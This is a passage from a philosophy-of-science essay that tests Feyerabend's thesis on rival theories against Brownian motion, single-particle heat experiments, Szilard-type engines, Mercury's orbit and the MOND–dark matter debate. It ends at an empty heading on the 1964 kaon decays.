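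Mayo (1986), a philosopher of statistics, offers a general reason why this kind of evidence is stronger. Nancy Cartwright had argued that scientists can infer a cause without accepting the theoretical laws that describe it. Mayo replied that they must also infer some laws about how the cause produces the experimental effects. On this view, Gouy's list of exclusions was incomplete evidence for a cause because it included no law connecting the heat of the water with the amount of motion.

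Still, a researcher might have found such a law without the kinetic theory. Careful measurements could have shown that a grain's mean square displacement is proportional to the absolute temperature and inversely proportional to the grain's radius and the liquid's viscosity, with the same constant for every material and every liquid. Even someone with no opinion about molecules would then have found it very hard to believe that the energy came from anything except the heat of the liquid.

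Nobody found this law before 1905. Felix Exner came closest, but he measured apparent speeds, and experimenters had no reason to measure displacements instead until Einstein and Smoluchowski developed their theories. The record therefore supports the claim that physicists found the decisive evidence with the help of a rival theory, but not Couvalis's claim that they could not have found it without one.

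### Gouy's atomism

Sirtes and Oberheim make a different argument against Laymon. They describe Gouy as a fervent atomist and say that only his atomism enabled him to conclude that Brownian motion refutes the exact second law. On their account, Gouy is an example of why rival theories are needed, though Laymon used him to argue the opposite.

An experimenter's beliefs do not change what an experiment shows. If an opponent of atomism had done Gouy's experiment, the mercury in the basement would still have stayed still, and it would have been equally good evidence that nothing was shaking the microscope. If Gouy's atomism had only led him to choose the subject, it would help explain how he made the discovery but would not affect how good his evidence was.

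But Gouy also used the kinetic theory as a premise. He dismissed unknown causes as unnecessary because that theory could explain the motion and, as Coko reports, had already explained many other phenomena. Different methods of estimating the size of molecules also agreed fairly well. Gouy therefore relied on a rival of T to dismiss an unknown energy source, which is the step where elimination is weakest.

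According to Sirtes and Oberheim, Laymon admitted that Gouy used "Maxwell-like models", suggested by atomic theories of random motion, but replied that Gouy did not use the concept of an atom in his arguments. That reply may work for Gouy's imaginary device for collecting work from a grain, but it does not work for Gouy's answer to the possibility of unknown causes, which depended on the success of the kinetic theory.

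Even so, Sirtes and Oberheim have not shown that atomism was necessary. They consider it no coincidence that Gouy saw the conflict sixty years after Brown, once Maxwell and Boltzmann had developed the kinetic theory. But the second law took its modern form only around 1850, so for at least twenty of those years there was no established law for the motion to contradict. Gouy used atomism to fill the gap in his evidence, but another physicist might have filled it by measuring displacements or finding better ways to exclude outside causes.

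### Mill's method

Sirtes and Oberheim also object to Laymon's description of Gouy's procedure as the method of concomitant variations, John Stuart Mill's name for finding causes by looking for a factor that varies with the effect. They argue that Gouy merely excluded factors and that none of his experiments showed a factor varying with Brownian motion.

They are right that Gouy argued against outside causes by elimination, but wrong about his results as a whole. As Coko describes them, Gouy found that the motion was stronger for smaller particles, in less viscous liquids and at higher temperatures. The effect of temperature was weak evidence because Gouy did not separate it from the effect of viscosity, though it otherwise looks like what Laymon needs.

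Mill's method of concomitant variations did not reliably lead researchers to the cause of Brownian motion either. Coko reports that William Ord said he was using this method when he attributed the motion to chemical changes in the liquid. Jevons had reasoned similarly about electricity. Giovanni Cantoni found that particles moved more in water than in alcohol, which has a lower specific heat, meaning that it takes less heat to warm by one degree. He thought this confirmed that the motion depends on differences in specific heat between the particles and the liquid. Coko thinks nobody else reproduced this relationship. The weakness that Couvalis found in elimination also affects Mill's method, since a factor can vary with the effect because both depend on something the experimenter has not considered.

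### Opponents before and after Perrin

Sirtes and Oberheim argue that Gouy's experiments persuaded at most the people who already accepted atomism, and that opponents held out until Perrin confirmed Einstein's predictions. These opponents included the energeticists, who wanted to base physics on energy instead of atoms. Opponents could look for a cause that T allows, as Siegmund Exner did when he proposed small currents, or try to show that the kinetic explanation failed. Sirtes and Oberheim think the opponents had legitimate reasons to expect an otherwise fruitful theory to succeed eventually.

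Failure to persuade is poor evidence that an argument is weak. People may not have read it, or may be strongly committed to the other side. Exner's explanation by currents, for example, remained popular even though Gouy's observations counted against it. Poincaré, by contrast, took Gouy seriously in 1904, although he was not yet convinced that atoms exist.

Perrin did not persuade everyone either. The physicist Pierre Duhem had still not accepted atoms when he died in 1916, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century* slightly overstates the case in saying that Perrin's experiments removed whatever opposition to atomism remained among scientists. Maiocchi notes that Jacques Duclaux was never satisfied with Perrin's defence of Stokes's law and was still criticising its use in 1937. If a few determined critics are enough to show that evidence is insufficient,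 then Perrin's evidence was insufficient too.

The conflicting reports about salts and acids gave opponents a reason to doubt that Gouy had eliminated every outside source, whereas Exner's measurements of 1900 gave them a reason to doubt only the kinetic explanation. If Gouy had really eliminated every outside source, T would have been false even if the kinetic theory had failed. Physicists who thought T was safer because its rival was in trouble were treating the case against T as dependent on that rival, as Feyerabend would have expected.

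Gouy probably made Brownian motion a serious anomaly for T without giving good enough reason to reject T. His evidence was stronger than Feyerabend's comparison with an "oddity" suggests. But basic facts were in dispute, and Gouy relied on the kinetic theory to dismiss unknown causes, so it is hard to accept Laymon's view that Gouy had refuted T without a rival.

### What Perrin established

Feyerabend's account also requires that Perrin's success gives us reason to believe what the kinetic theory implies about heat. Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, challenges the usual story that Perrin proved atoms are real. He argues that Perrin's work gave the kinetic theory what he calls empirical grounding. A theory is empirically grounded if scientists can determine the values of its important quantities from measurements, and different methods agree.

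These measurements depend on the kinetic theory. To calculate N from the movement of resin grains, Perrin had to assume equations that come from the kinetic theory and not from T. Van Fraassen compares this with Newtonian physics, where measuring mass relies on Newton's laws. He imagines a follower of Descartes, whose physics excluded Newton's forces, asking how such measurements could be evidence for Newton. An energeticist could have asked Perrin the same question.

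A measurement can depend on a theory and still produce evidence against it. Van Fraassen adopts the philosopher Clark Glymour's requirement that the same procedure could have given a result that conflicts with the theory. Perrin's work meets this requirement, because the various methods could have yielded very different values of N. Henri measured displacements much larger than Einstein's formula predicted, which implied too small a value of N, and people did count this against the theory.

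van Fraassen's reading creates a problem for Feyerabend, however. A theory can be empirically grounded without being true, and van Fraassen points out that the version Perrin used was not fully adequate. It treated molecules as perfectly hard, perfectly elastic spheres, which contemporary research had already ruled out as an exact description. If Perrin's success shows only that the kinetic theory was a good scientific theory, it does not follow that heat really turns into motion in the water.

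Feyerabend can reply that he does not need the whole kinetic theory to be true. The conflict with T comes from the claim that the random agitation of the water, at an energy set by its temperature, drives the grains. That claim does not require molecules to be hard spheres, and it survived later changes in how physicists pictured them. But this reply also reduces what the rival has to contribute, and the narrower hypothesis that the evidence supports is less like the comprehensive alternative theory that Feyerabend wanted scientists to develop.

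George Smith and Raghav Seth separate the evidence about grains from the evidence about molecules. Perrin could work out the average energy of his grains from how they thinned out with height, but he needed a further assumption to say that the water molecules have the same average energy. In *Implications for Molecular-Kinetic Theory* (2020), they ask what Perrin's findings could contribute to the kinetic theory without that assumption. The findings might be a successful test of the claim that molecular motion causes Brownian motion. They might also ground the theory by fixing the values of its basic quantities, or might make certain hypothetical molecular processes more credible by showing that visible grains behave in similar ways.

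The case against T needs evidence that the grains take energy from the heat of the liquid, but not the exact energy of a molecule. A physicist could therefore be cautious about how much Perrin had shown about molecules and still think Perrin had given good reason to reject the exact second law.

### The argument against Kuhn

Sirtes and Oberheim direct the case against Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists in mature fields spend most of their time doing what he called normal science. They use a shared paradigm, a set of basic assumptions and model solutions, to solve puzzles. Some puzzles resist solution and become anomalies, and serious anomalies can lead to a crisis and a new paradigm. On this account, scientists do not need rival theories to find the problems that eventually overturn their own, because commitment to the paradigm encourages detailed work that will reveal them.

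If scientists needed the kinetic theory to recognise that Brownian motion refuted phenomenological thermodynamics, then work within phenomenological thermodynamics did not produce the anomaly that showed its limits. Sirtes and Oberheim argue that one such case is enough to show that Kuhn's account is wrong. That is true if Kuhn meant that every revolution begins with an anomaly from inside the old paradigm, but one exception is much weaker evidence against him if he was describing how science usually works.

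The history also fits Kuhn's categories poorly. Sirtes and Oberheim describe atomists and energeticists as groups with different laws, models and values, whose central concepts could not be translated exactly into each other's terms. But some of the most important physicists worked on both theories. Rudolf Clausius helped to formulate the second law of thermodynamics and was a founder of the kinetic theory of gases. People who understood both theories could compare them, and researchers on either side could agree how many micrometres a grain had moved.

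Feyerabend used this overlap against Kuhn. In a 1970 essay that Gillies discusses, he argued that physics in the middle third of the nineteenth century had three incompatible points of view: mechanics (including the kinetic theory), the phenomenological theory of heat, and the electrodynamics of Faraday and Maxwell. He suspected that long periods with a single paradigm were rare or had never existed, and asked why scientists should not develop alternatives all the time.

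That is a reasonable challenge to Kuhn's history, but it makes Brownian motion a weaker test of his advice. Physicists had developed the kinetic theory to explain the behaviour of gases, not to find faults in thermodynamics, and it was available when Gouy needed it. Few specialists in thermodynamics had tried to explain Brownian motion and failed, since for decades most of the people who studied it were botanists, chemists and physiologists. The case is good evidence that an existing rival can expose a problem that specialists have overlooked, but it provides little evidence about how many problems they would have found by working harder on their own theory.

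## Later measurements of heat and motion in single particles

Feyerabend said that the laws of nature prevent anyone from measuring a grain's path, or the heat it takes from the water, precisely enough to refute T directly. Physicists could make neither measurement when he first made the argument in the early 1960s. They have since measured the path with an optical trap, which neither Gouy nor Perrin could have built. The trap is a tightly focused laser beam that pulls a small transparent bead towards the beam's brightest point. The pull grows with the bead's distance from that point, as a spring's does, and physicists locate the bead from the light that passes it.

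### The speed of a single bead

To measure a bead's actual speed, an experimenter has to locate it at least twice before friction changes its motion. *Roadmap for Optical Tweezers* (2022) gives the time available as about a microsecond for a typical small particle in liquid. For a one-micrometre sphere in water, the time is less than a tenth of that, and the sphere moves less than 0.2 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom, before it runs out.

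Air resists motion far less than water does, so a bead in air keeps its speed longer, but it also falls. In *Brownian motion at short time scales* (2012), Li and Raizen describe earlier attempts to deal with the falling. One team used particles about 0.2 micrometres across, which sink slowly, and another ran its experiment in free fall in the Bremen drop tower. Neither had a detector good enough to measure the particles' speed.

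In 2010 Li, Raizen and colleagues held a silica bead 3 micrometres across in a laser trap in air. Such a bead typically moves at about 0.4 millimetres a second and keeps its speed for about 50 microseconds, so it travels about 20 nanometres in that time. According to *Optomechanics of Levitated Dielectric Particles* (2013), the measurement noise was about 4.8 per cent of the typical speed, and the team recorded 4 million velocities at each air pressure.

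The distribution of the bead's velocities was the same at every pressure, which is evidence against an unknown outside source supplying its energy at a constant rate. With such a source, the bead would have sped up in thinner air, which resists motion less, until it was again losing energy as fast as it gained it. Halving the resistance would have doubled the average of the squared speed. The kinetic theory predicts no change as long as the temperature stays the same. A physicist who held only T could also have made this comparison, given the equipment, because it requires no assumption about molecules.

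Measurements in liquid needed still better detectors. *Direct observation of ballistic Brownian motion on a single particle* (2010) reported a detector that could locate a bead to within a tenth of a nanometre, tens of millions of times a second. The detector showed the bead beginning to move in a straight line over the shortest intervals. In 2014 Kheifets, Raizen and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had measured the velocity itself, for beads a few micrometres across in water and acetone.

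Their beads moved slightly more slowly than the simplest version of the kinetic theory predicts, because a bead in liquid pushes some of the liquid along with it. This adds half the mass of the displaced liquid to the bead's own. For a silica bead twice as dense as water, the added mass lowers the typical speed by about 11 per cent. Experimenters have also sorted stretches of a bead's path by the bead's velocity at the start of each stretch, as in *Observation of Super-ballistic Brownian Motion in Liquid* (2025).

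One result known in Feyerabend's time might have suggested that a Brownian particle's path could not be measured, even in principle. In 1933 the physicist Reinhold Fürth drew an analogy between Brownian motion and quantum mechanics, in a paper that Peliti and Muratore-Ginanneschi (2020) introduced and translated. Heisenberg's uncertainty relation sets a lower limit of ħ/2m on the product of the spreads in a particle's position and velocity, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and m is the particle's mass. Fürth found a relation of the same form for diffusing particles, with the diffusion coefficient D in place of ħ/2m. For a one-micrometre sphere in water, D is about four million times the quantum limit.

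But Fürth's relation applies only where diffusion describes the motion accurately, which it does not over the very short times of the modern experiments. The quantum limit is far too small to matter for a visible bead. So Feyerabend was right that nobody could measure the path in 1900 or in 1962, but wrong that the laws of nature prevented it.

### Runs in which entropy falls

The heat is harder to measure. Experiments on it usually test the fluctuation theorem, a result from the 1990s about how often a small system runs against the second law. Let Σ be the entropy that one run of an experiment produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant k (the gas constant R divided by Avogadro's number). For a bead in water at temperature θ, Σ is the energy that the run turns into heat, divided by kθ. At 20 °C, kθ is about 4.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The theorem, as Nieuwenhuizen and Allahverdyan write it in their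 *Comment on "Experimental violations of the second law of thermodynamics"* (2002), is

Pr(Σ = A) / Pr(Σ = −A) = e^A.

A run that produces an amount A of entropy is e^A times as likely as one that consumes the same amount. The laws of mechanics also work in reverse, so every path that produces A has a reversed path that consumes it, but the bead and the water are e^A times less likely to start in the state that leads to the reversed path.

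Suppose, for example, that every run either produces or consumes exactly 2 units of entropy. Runs that produce entropy would then outnumber runs that consume it by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. In every 1,000 runs, about 881 would produce entropy and 119 would consume it, for an average of about 1.5 units produced per run. If the amount were 20 units instead of 2, only about one run in 500 million would consume entropy. Stirring a cup of tea produces vastly more than 20 units, so nobody will ever see the reverse process, in which the tea pushes the spoon.

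Wang, Sevick and colleagues tested the theorem in *Experimental demonstration of violations of the second law of thermodynamics* (2002). In each of 540 runs, they held a latex bead 6.3 micrometres across in a weak optical trap in water, then moved the trap at 1.25 micrometres a second and recorded the bead's position. Usually the bead lagged behind the centre of the trap, so the trap did work pulling it through the water. But sometimes random motion carried the bead ahead of the centre, and then the bead pulled on the trap. When this happened enough during a run, the bead did more work on the trap than the trap did on it, using energy from the heat of the water.

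In very short runs, entropy was consumed almost as often as it was produced, according to the Foresight Institute's *Molecular machines might temporarily escape entropy*. Beyond about two seconds, no runs consumed entropy. Given the size of the bead and the speed of the trap, friction turns about 9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules into heat every second once the bead keeps pace with the trap. This is about 23 units of entropy per second, so a run that still consumed entropy overall after two seconds would be extremely unlikely. In a second experiment, described in *Fluctuations and Irreversibility*, Carberry, Reid and colleagues (2004) suddenly strengthened a stationary trap and again found agreement with the theory.

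Physics World's *Small systems defy second law* called the 2002 result by Wang and colleagues the first experimental demonstration of a deviation from the second law. That overlooks Smoluchowski, who said in 1912 that Brownian motion contradicts the law. Wang and colleagues could determine how much energy each run gained or lost, which Perrin could not do for his grains.

### Are these direct tests?

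The experiment with the moving trap comes closer to a direct test of T than anything Perrin did. Experimenters calculate the work in each run by ordinary mechanics, multiplying the force of the trap by the distance the trap moves. To find the force, they need to know the trap's stiffness. They often get it by watching the bead jiggle in a stationary trap and assuming that the bead has the average energy predicted by the kinetic theory. But they can also drag the bead through water at a known speed and use Stokes's law, which treats water as a continuous fluid. Boltzmann's constant also comes from the kinetic theory, but it only sets the unit of entropy, so a physicist who rejected molecules could still see that some runs yielded work.

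That physicist would not have to agree that the work came from the heat of the water, because nobody in these experiments measured the water getting colder. The heat was calculated from the work and the energy stored in the trap, so energy from an unknown source would also be counted as heat. The trap also shines a laser into the specimen, so an experimenter would have to vary the laser's power and wavelength to rule out light as the cause, much as Gouy varied his lamp.

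A better thermometer would not settle the matter. If a bead takes an amount of heat kθ from the cubic micrometre of water around it, the water cools by about a billionth of a degree. According to the kinetic theory, the temperature of so small a volume already fluctuates by about half a thousandth of a degree, more than 500,000 times as much. Averaging over repeated runs would reduce this noise, but bringing it down to the size of the effect would take about 300 billion runs, or nearly ten thousand years at one run a second. The heat would also spread out of that volume within a few millionths of a second, too quickly for anyone to measure it.

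Feyerabend was close to right that the heat cannot be measured directly. No law forbids the measurement, but the fluctuations make it hopeless in practice, and better engineering cannot remove them. This reason for giving up on a direct test comes from the kinetic theory, and someone who believed only T would expect a sufficiently sensitive thermometer to work.

But experimenters can trace the energy to the water without measuring the heat. Today, even experimenters with no interest in molecules could show that a bead's average energy is proportional to the absolute temperature and doesn't depend on the air pressure, the bead's material or the laser's brightness. It would then be unreasonable to keep looking for an outside source. So a direct refutation of T, or something very close to one, is possible in principle. It became practical about a century after physicists had used the kinetic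 theory to reject the exact law. This weakens Feyerabend's claim that a rival was indispensable, but it hardly affects his advice to develop rival theories, since physicists in 1900 had no lasers with which to do these experiments.

### Which second law?

Nieuwenhuizen and Allahverdyan denied that Wang and colleagues had observed any violation of the second law, and held that the experiment confirmed it. They argued that the law is about the average production of entropy, and that the fluctuation theorem implies this average is positive. They added that no formulation they knew of had required every run to produce entropy.

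They are right about the law physicists now use, but Feyerabend's example concerns an older one. The works they cite all date from long after physicists accepted the statistical view. Phenomenological thermodynamics assigned a system in equilibrium one definite energy at a given temperature, with no fluctuations to average over. Wang's experiment contradicts this older law and supports the newer one, and the dispute over the word "violation" is mostly about which of the two should be called the second law.

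After a single run, the experimenter can move the trap back and let the bead settle, and the theory gives a small but real chance that the whole cycle yields net work. This answers an objection that someone defending the old law might raise, that a single run is not a cycle because the bead ends up in a different position relative to the trap.

Earman and Norton (1998), in *Exorcist XIV*, distinguish two ways the second law might fail. In a "straight" violation, the entropy of an isolated system decreases. In an "embellished" violation, someone can reliably use such decreases to obtain work. They count Brownian motion as a straight violation, as Poincaré and Einstein did, and point out that it does no useful work for us, such as lifting weights. Feyerabend's case against T needs only a straight violation.

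### Smoluchowski's trapdoor

Physicists tried to design machines that would produce an embellished violation of the second law. In 1907 Svedberg, who had measured the motion of platinum particles, proposed surrounding a suspension of charged particles with a lead casing. Their jiggling would make the particles radiate, the casing would absorb the radiation and warm up, and an engine could run on the difference in temperature. Earman and Norton reply that the casing would also radiate energy back to the particles. If the particles cooled, they would absorb more than they gave out until the temperatures were equal again.

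In Smoluchowski's simpler example, a wall divides a container of particles, and a small hole in the wall has a flap that opens in only one direction. Particles should pass through the hole but not return, and the growing difference in pressure could drive an engine. Bennett (1987) discusses the same idea for air, with a miniature spring-loaded trapdoor replacing the petrol-driven compressor of a pneumatic drill.

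The trapdoor fails because it is also at the temperature of its surroundings. If opening it takes an energy ε, the chance that a particle from the permitted side has enough energy to open it depends on the factor e^(−ε/kθ). But the flap has its own thermal motion, and the chance that this motion opens it depends on the same factor. While it is open, particles can go back. If ε is 5kθ, the factor is about 1 in 150 in both directions. Changing the stiffness of the spring changes both flows equally. A colder flap would work, but the device would then run on a difference in temperature, like any heat engine. Richard Feynman later analysed a ratchet and its catch in much this way.

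Smoluchowski expressed his weaker version of the second law as a limit. If W is the work that an automatic device gains from heat at a single temperature in time t, then W/t approaches zero as t grows. Szilard (1964), in a paper first published in German in 1929, compared this to a game of chance in which a player sometimes wins but cannot expect to profit in the long run.

Machines that run on random jostling have another source of energy. The American Physical Society describes one in which physicists at the University of Twente used 2,000 bouncing beads to turn a paddle whose vanes had tape on one side. The beads lost more energy when they hit the taped side, so the paddle tended to turn one way. This doesn't violate the second law, because keeping the beads bouncing takes energy from outside.

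### Feyerabend's engine and the replies to it

Smoluchowski was less sure about a device with an intelligent operator, who could watch the fluctuations and act at the right moment. Szilard's paper took up this case with an imaginary engine containing a single molecule. The operator slides a partition into the middle of a cylinder, finds out which side the molecule is on, and lets it push the partition to the far end while the surroundings keep the gas warm. If the partition divides the cylinder in half, each cycle yields work of

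kθ ln 2,

or about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 20 °C. Szilard argued that finding the molecule must produce at least enough entropy, on average, to cancel the gain.

Feyerabend's 1966 paper on perpetual motion of the second kind challenged that explanation, and Popper made a similar proposal. The idea is to connect the piston to weights so that it lifts one whichever way it moves. Nobody then has to know where the molecule is, so entropy produced by finding out cannot be what saves the second law. Popper did not think his version could refute the law, only that Szilard had given the wrong reason for it.

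Earman and Norton (1999), in the second part of *Exorcist XIV*, mention Feyerabend's and Popper's proposals only in passing, but they agree that appeals to information do little to defend the second law. Szilard calculated how much entropy measurement produces by assuming that the law holds for the whole apparatus. If that assumption is true, the engine fails however much entropy measurement produces. If it is false, the claim that measurement produces this entropy needs an independent justification, and Earman and Norton do not think anyone has given one. The same dilemma applies to Rolf Landauer's later proposal, which attributes the entropy to erasing the operator's memory.

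Earman and Norton think engines of this kind fail for the reason Smoluchowski gave. In one of Charles Bennett's designs, a keel tips to show which side the molecule is on. A keel light enough for one molecule to tip would rock wildly under the repeated impacts, so its position would not show where the molecule was. They say some of the other designs are described in too little detail for anyone to tell whether they fail in the same way. In *The Worst Thought Experiment*, Norton later criticised the whole literature on Szilard's engine for considering fluctuations in the gas but ignoring them in the machinery.

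The same objection applies to Feyerabend's engine. Its piston must be light enough for a single molecule to move, so it has a thermal energy of about ½kθ along its line of motion, nearly as much as the 0.69kθ that a cycle is supposed to yield. The shutter and the catches that hold the weights will also move randomly. Parts heavy enough to stay still would need work to operate, and a catch firm enough to hold a weight must lose energy when it closes. Nobody has built an engine that avoids these problems and reliably turns heat from one source into work.

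Mechanics alone does not rule out a perpetual motion machine. Earman and Norton describe imaginary forces that conserve energy and work equally well in reverse, but would push particles to one side of a membrane and so drive such a machine. These forces break a further rule that ordinary mechanical systems obey, and there is no sign of them in nature. Physicists therefore rule out these machines in practice because of what they know about molecules and the forces between them, which phenomenological thermodynamics deliberately left out.

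## Other cases from physics and astronomy

Feyerabend thought Brownian motion was typical of how general theories fail, but it is only one example that he chose himself. Other episodes can test his claim. In each, it matters when scientists first knew the awkward fact, when they began to treat it as a refutation, and whether they already had a rival theory.

### Mercury's orbit

Mercury orbits the sun in an ellipse that slowly turns, so the point where the planet is closest to the sun, the perihelion, moves forward. Seen from the earth, it advances by about 5,600 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In *Against Method*, Feyerabend attributes 5,026 of these arcseconds to the drift of the astronomers' reference system and 531 to the pull of the other planets. Newton's theory leaves the remaining 43 unexplained.

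The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found this excess in 1859. According to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*, he put it at 38 arcseconds, and Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 42.95 in 1882. Le Verrier had good reason to suspect unseen matter. Uranus had also strayed from its predicted path, and in 1846 Johann Galle had found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had calculated for an unknown planet.

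This time the suspected planet, Vulcan, was supposed to lie inside Mercury's orbit. Observers reported seeing it several times. Astronomers looked for it during the eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908, but *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) notes that nobody found credible evidence of it. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that Vulcan would have needed 1.6 times the mass of Mercury, in which case people might have noticed it in antiquity.

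Other astronomers suspected that the law of gravity was wrong. Asaph Hall calculated that the excess would disappear if the sun's pull weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, as *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) reports. When the exponent is 2 + ε, a nearly circular orbit turns by about 180° × ε in each revolution. Mercury completes about 415 revolutions a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. But the same exponent would turn the moon's orbit by about an extra 140 arcseconds a century, and Ernest Brown's work on the moon's motion in the early 1900s ruled that out. Hall's law was a rival to T, but he had chosen its exponent to fit the anomaly.

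Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, had no number to adjust. It adds an advance, in radians per revolution, of

6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the long axis of the orbit and e a measure of how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 43 arcseconds a century. In 1919 astronomers also confirmed the theory's prediction that the sun bends starlight. Most physicists then accepted that the excess counted against Newton's theory, though a few critics of relativity went on promoting Vulcan.

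So astronomers knew of the anomaly for more than half a century before they generally treated it as a refutation, and they came to do so because a successful rival appeared. But they had found the anomaly without relativity, and Hall already suspected in the 1890s that it might count against Newton's law. The case also doesn't show that a rival was indispensable. Enough observations of the space near the sun could have excluded a hidden planet and then hidden dust, leaving very few ways to defend T.

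Feyerabend added a caveat about how well relativity explains the orbit. The 43 arcseconds remain after a long classical calculation accounts for the pull of the other planets. The relativistic part of the calculation treats the sun as the only body in an otherwise empty universe. A purely relativistic explanation would start from equations for all the planets and show that they reduce to the classical result plus the correction. Feyerabend said nobody had done this because nobody could solve those equations, and he called the approximations ad hoc.

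The complaint fairly describes the 1915 calculation. It is weaker now, because in 1938 Einstein, Leopold Infeld and Banesh Hoffmann derived approximate equations of motion for several bodies from relativity, and astronomers use equations of this kind to compute the positions of the planets. The complaint still shows how much a rival can depend on T, because without accurate Newtonian calculations nobody would have known there were 43 arcseconds to explain.

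### Merritt's three tests of dark matter

Astronomers now face the same choice between unseen matter and a new law of gravity. If Newton's law holds and the visible matter is all there is, stars and gas in the outer parts of spiral galaxies should orbit more slowly the farther out they are. Instead, their speed stays roughly constant. The standard cosmological model (T in this case) explains this with dark matter, an unknown substance that makes up about 85 per cent of all matter.

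The rival is modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND, which the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed in 1983. It changes the law of motion or gravity at accelerations below a₀, about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. Far below that value, the acceleration a of a star at distance R from a galaxy of mass M satisfies

a²/a₀ = GM/R².

For a circular orbit at speed V, a is V²/R. Substituting this makes R cancel:

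V⁴ = GMa₀.

The speed therefore doesn't depend on distance. A galaxy with 100 billion solar masses of stars and gas should rotate at about 200 kilometres a second, and one with a sixteenth of that mass at half that speed. Milgrom designed the theory to make the speed constant, but the link between speed and visible mass was a further prediction, which later observations confirmed.

Merritt, an astrophysicist, argues that this success turns three disappointing searches into indirect refutations of the standard model.

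The first search is for dark-matter particles in the laboratory. MOND doesn't need these particles, but the model implies that they pass through every detector on earth, with a density near the sun of about a gram in a cube 1,000 kilometres on a side. Detectors have become about ten million times more sensitive since the 1980s without finding any. But the model doesn't specify how strongly the particles interact with ordinary matter, so its defenders can always suppose the interaction is too weak to detect.

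The second search is for small clumps of dark matter around the Milky Way. Simulations predict about 500 with more than ten million solar masses each, but astronomers know of only a few dozen small satellite galaxies, and no telescope has found convincing evidence of radiation from the clumps. Supporters of the standard model reply that most clumps never formed many stars. Supporters of MOND suppose that the satellites are debris from past encounters between large galaxies. Such debris should orbit in a thin sheet, mostly in one direction, and many of the satellites lie near a single plane.

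Merritt's third test concerns friction. A satellite galaxy moving through dark matter should lose energy and sink inwards. Merritt estimates that the orbit of a satellite with ten billion solar masses, starting 160,000 light years out, would halve in size in about three billion years. The loss is far too slow to observe directly, so astronomers calculate the orbits backwards in time. Merritt cites calculations in which the present orbits of the brighter satellites require improbable starting conditions. Under MOND there would be much less friction.

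Some of these tests fit Feyerabend's schema better than others. The energy loss of a satellite resembles the heat taken up by a Brownian grain, in that T predicts a definite process that nobody can measure directly. But T never predicted a definite signal in the laboratory search. Suppose someone gives T a probability of 0.95 and MOND 0.05, and thinks that if T is true, the detectors had an even chance of succeeding by now. Their failure lowers the probability of T only to about 0.90, so nearly all of the case against T has to come from MOND's successes with galaxies.

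More sensitive detectors have still found no dark matter. One of them, LUX-ZEPLIN, a tank of liquid xenon deep underground in South Dakota, reported on 280 days of data in 2025. Merritt also argued that neutrinos, which no shield can stop, would soon make it difficult or impossible to recognise a dark-matter signal. In 2024 two other xenon experiments reported their first signs of neutrinos from the sun. But this barrier is more like the one that protected Galileo's law than one set by a law of nature, because neutrinos from the sun have a known direction and a predictable range of energies. They make the search slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

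### Applying the rule to the rival

Duerr and Wolf (2023), in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, agree with Feyerabend that a rival can magnify the weaknesses of an accepted theory. They think MOND has done this, and that it gives physicists a reason to test gravity at very low accelerations, where nobody has tested it thoroughly. But they call it "rhetorical razzle-dazzle" to conclude that the accepted theory is "effectively refuted", because galaxies are complicated and the anomalies may come from crude simulations of ordinary gas and stars.

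Duerr and Wolf add that MOND itself has failed direct tests. Its original form does not account for the bending of light or for Mercury's orbit. Physicists later built a relativistic version, TeVeS, but observations of gravitational waves and light from two colliding neutron stars were strong evidence against it.

Merritt found that his argument about the laboratory search no longer worked when he reversed it, with MOND as the established theory. MOND predicts that the detectors will find nothing, so there is no anomaly for the standard model to explain. Galaxy clusters are a harder case, because even with Milgrom's law, the visible matter in a cluster supplies only about half of the gravity needed to explain how its galaxies and gas move. A supporter of MOND can suppose that the rest comes from ordinary matter too faint to see, or from some kind of neutrino. So MOND has the kind of anomaly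 that Feyerabend's schema requires, one that is hard to turn into a direct refutation.

The standard model, now in the role of T′, explains the missing gravity with dark matter. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid (2022), in *MOND and meta-empirical theory assessment*, list several other kinds of evidence for this model. In the early universe, radiation pushed ordinary matter apart while gravity pulled it together, but only gravity acted on dark matter. The two kinds of matter therefore left different marks on the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that remains from that time, and physicists can use these marks to calculate the amount of each. Duerr and Wolf quote the view that theorists predicted this pattern long before anyone observed it. In the Bullet Cluster, where two clusters have collided, the bending of light shows that the centre of gravity lies away from most of the ordinary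 matter.

Merritt's reasoning against dark matter therefore implies that these successes make the clusters an indirect refutation of MOND. Merritt replies that clusters are difficult for both theories, and that in 2020 Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złosnik produced a relativistic version of MOND that fits the microwave background without dark matter. Duerr and Wolf object that Skordis and Złosnik built this version to fit data they already had. Merritt had used Worrall's principle to discount adjustments made to the standard model after the data were known, and the same principle applies to this version of MOND.

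Merritt's restriction to areas where both theories can make valid predictions favours MOND, because it excludes much of the large-scale evidence for dark matter. Without that restriction, the standard model has the better case. Feyerabend's schema can't determine which comparison is right, and it leads to opposite conclusions depending on which anomaly one starts from.

Newer tests have not saved MOND either. Some pairs of stars orbit each other so far apart that their accelerations fall below a₀. Kyu-Hyun Chae reported in 2023 that such pairs move faster than Newton's law predicts, but Indranil Banik and colleagues, using data from the same satellite, concluded that their motions fit Newton's law. In 2024 Harry Desmond and colleagues found that common versions of MOND that fit galaxy data conflict with tracking data from the Cassini spacecraft near Saturn.

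MOND has still given its opponents something to explain. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid quote a review in which two supporters of the standard model call it a "real challenge" to understand why motions in galaxies follow the visible matter so closely. Astronomers might have found these regularities without Milgrom, but they learned from his theory which quantities to compare. This supports the anomaly importation thesis but leaves open whether T is false.

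### The kaon decays of 1964

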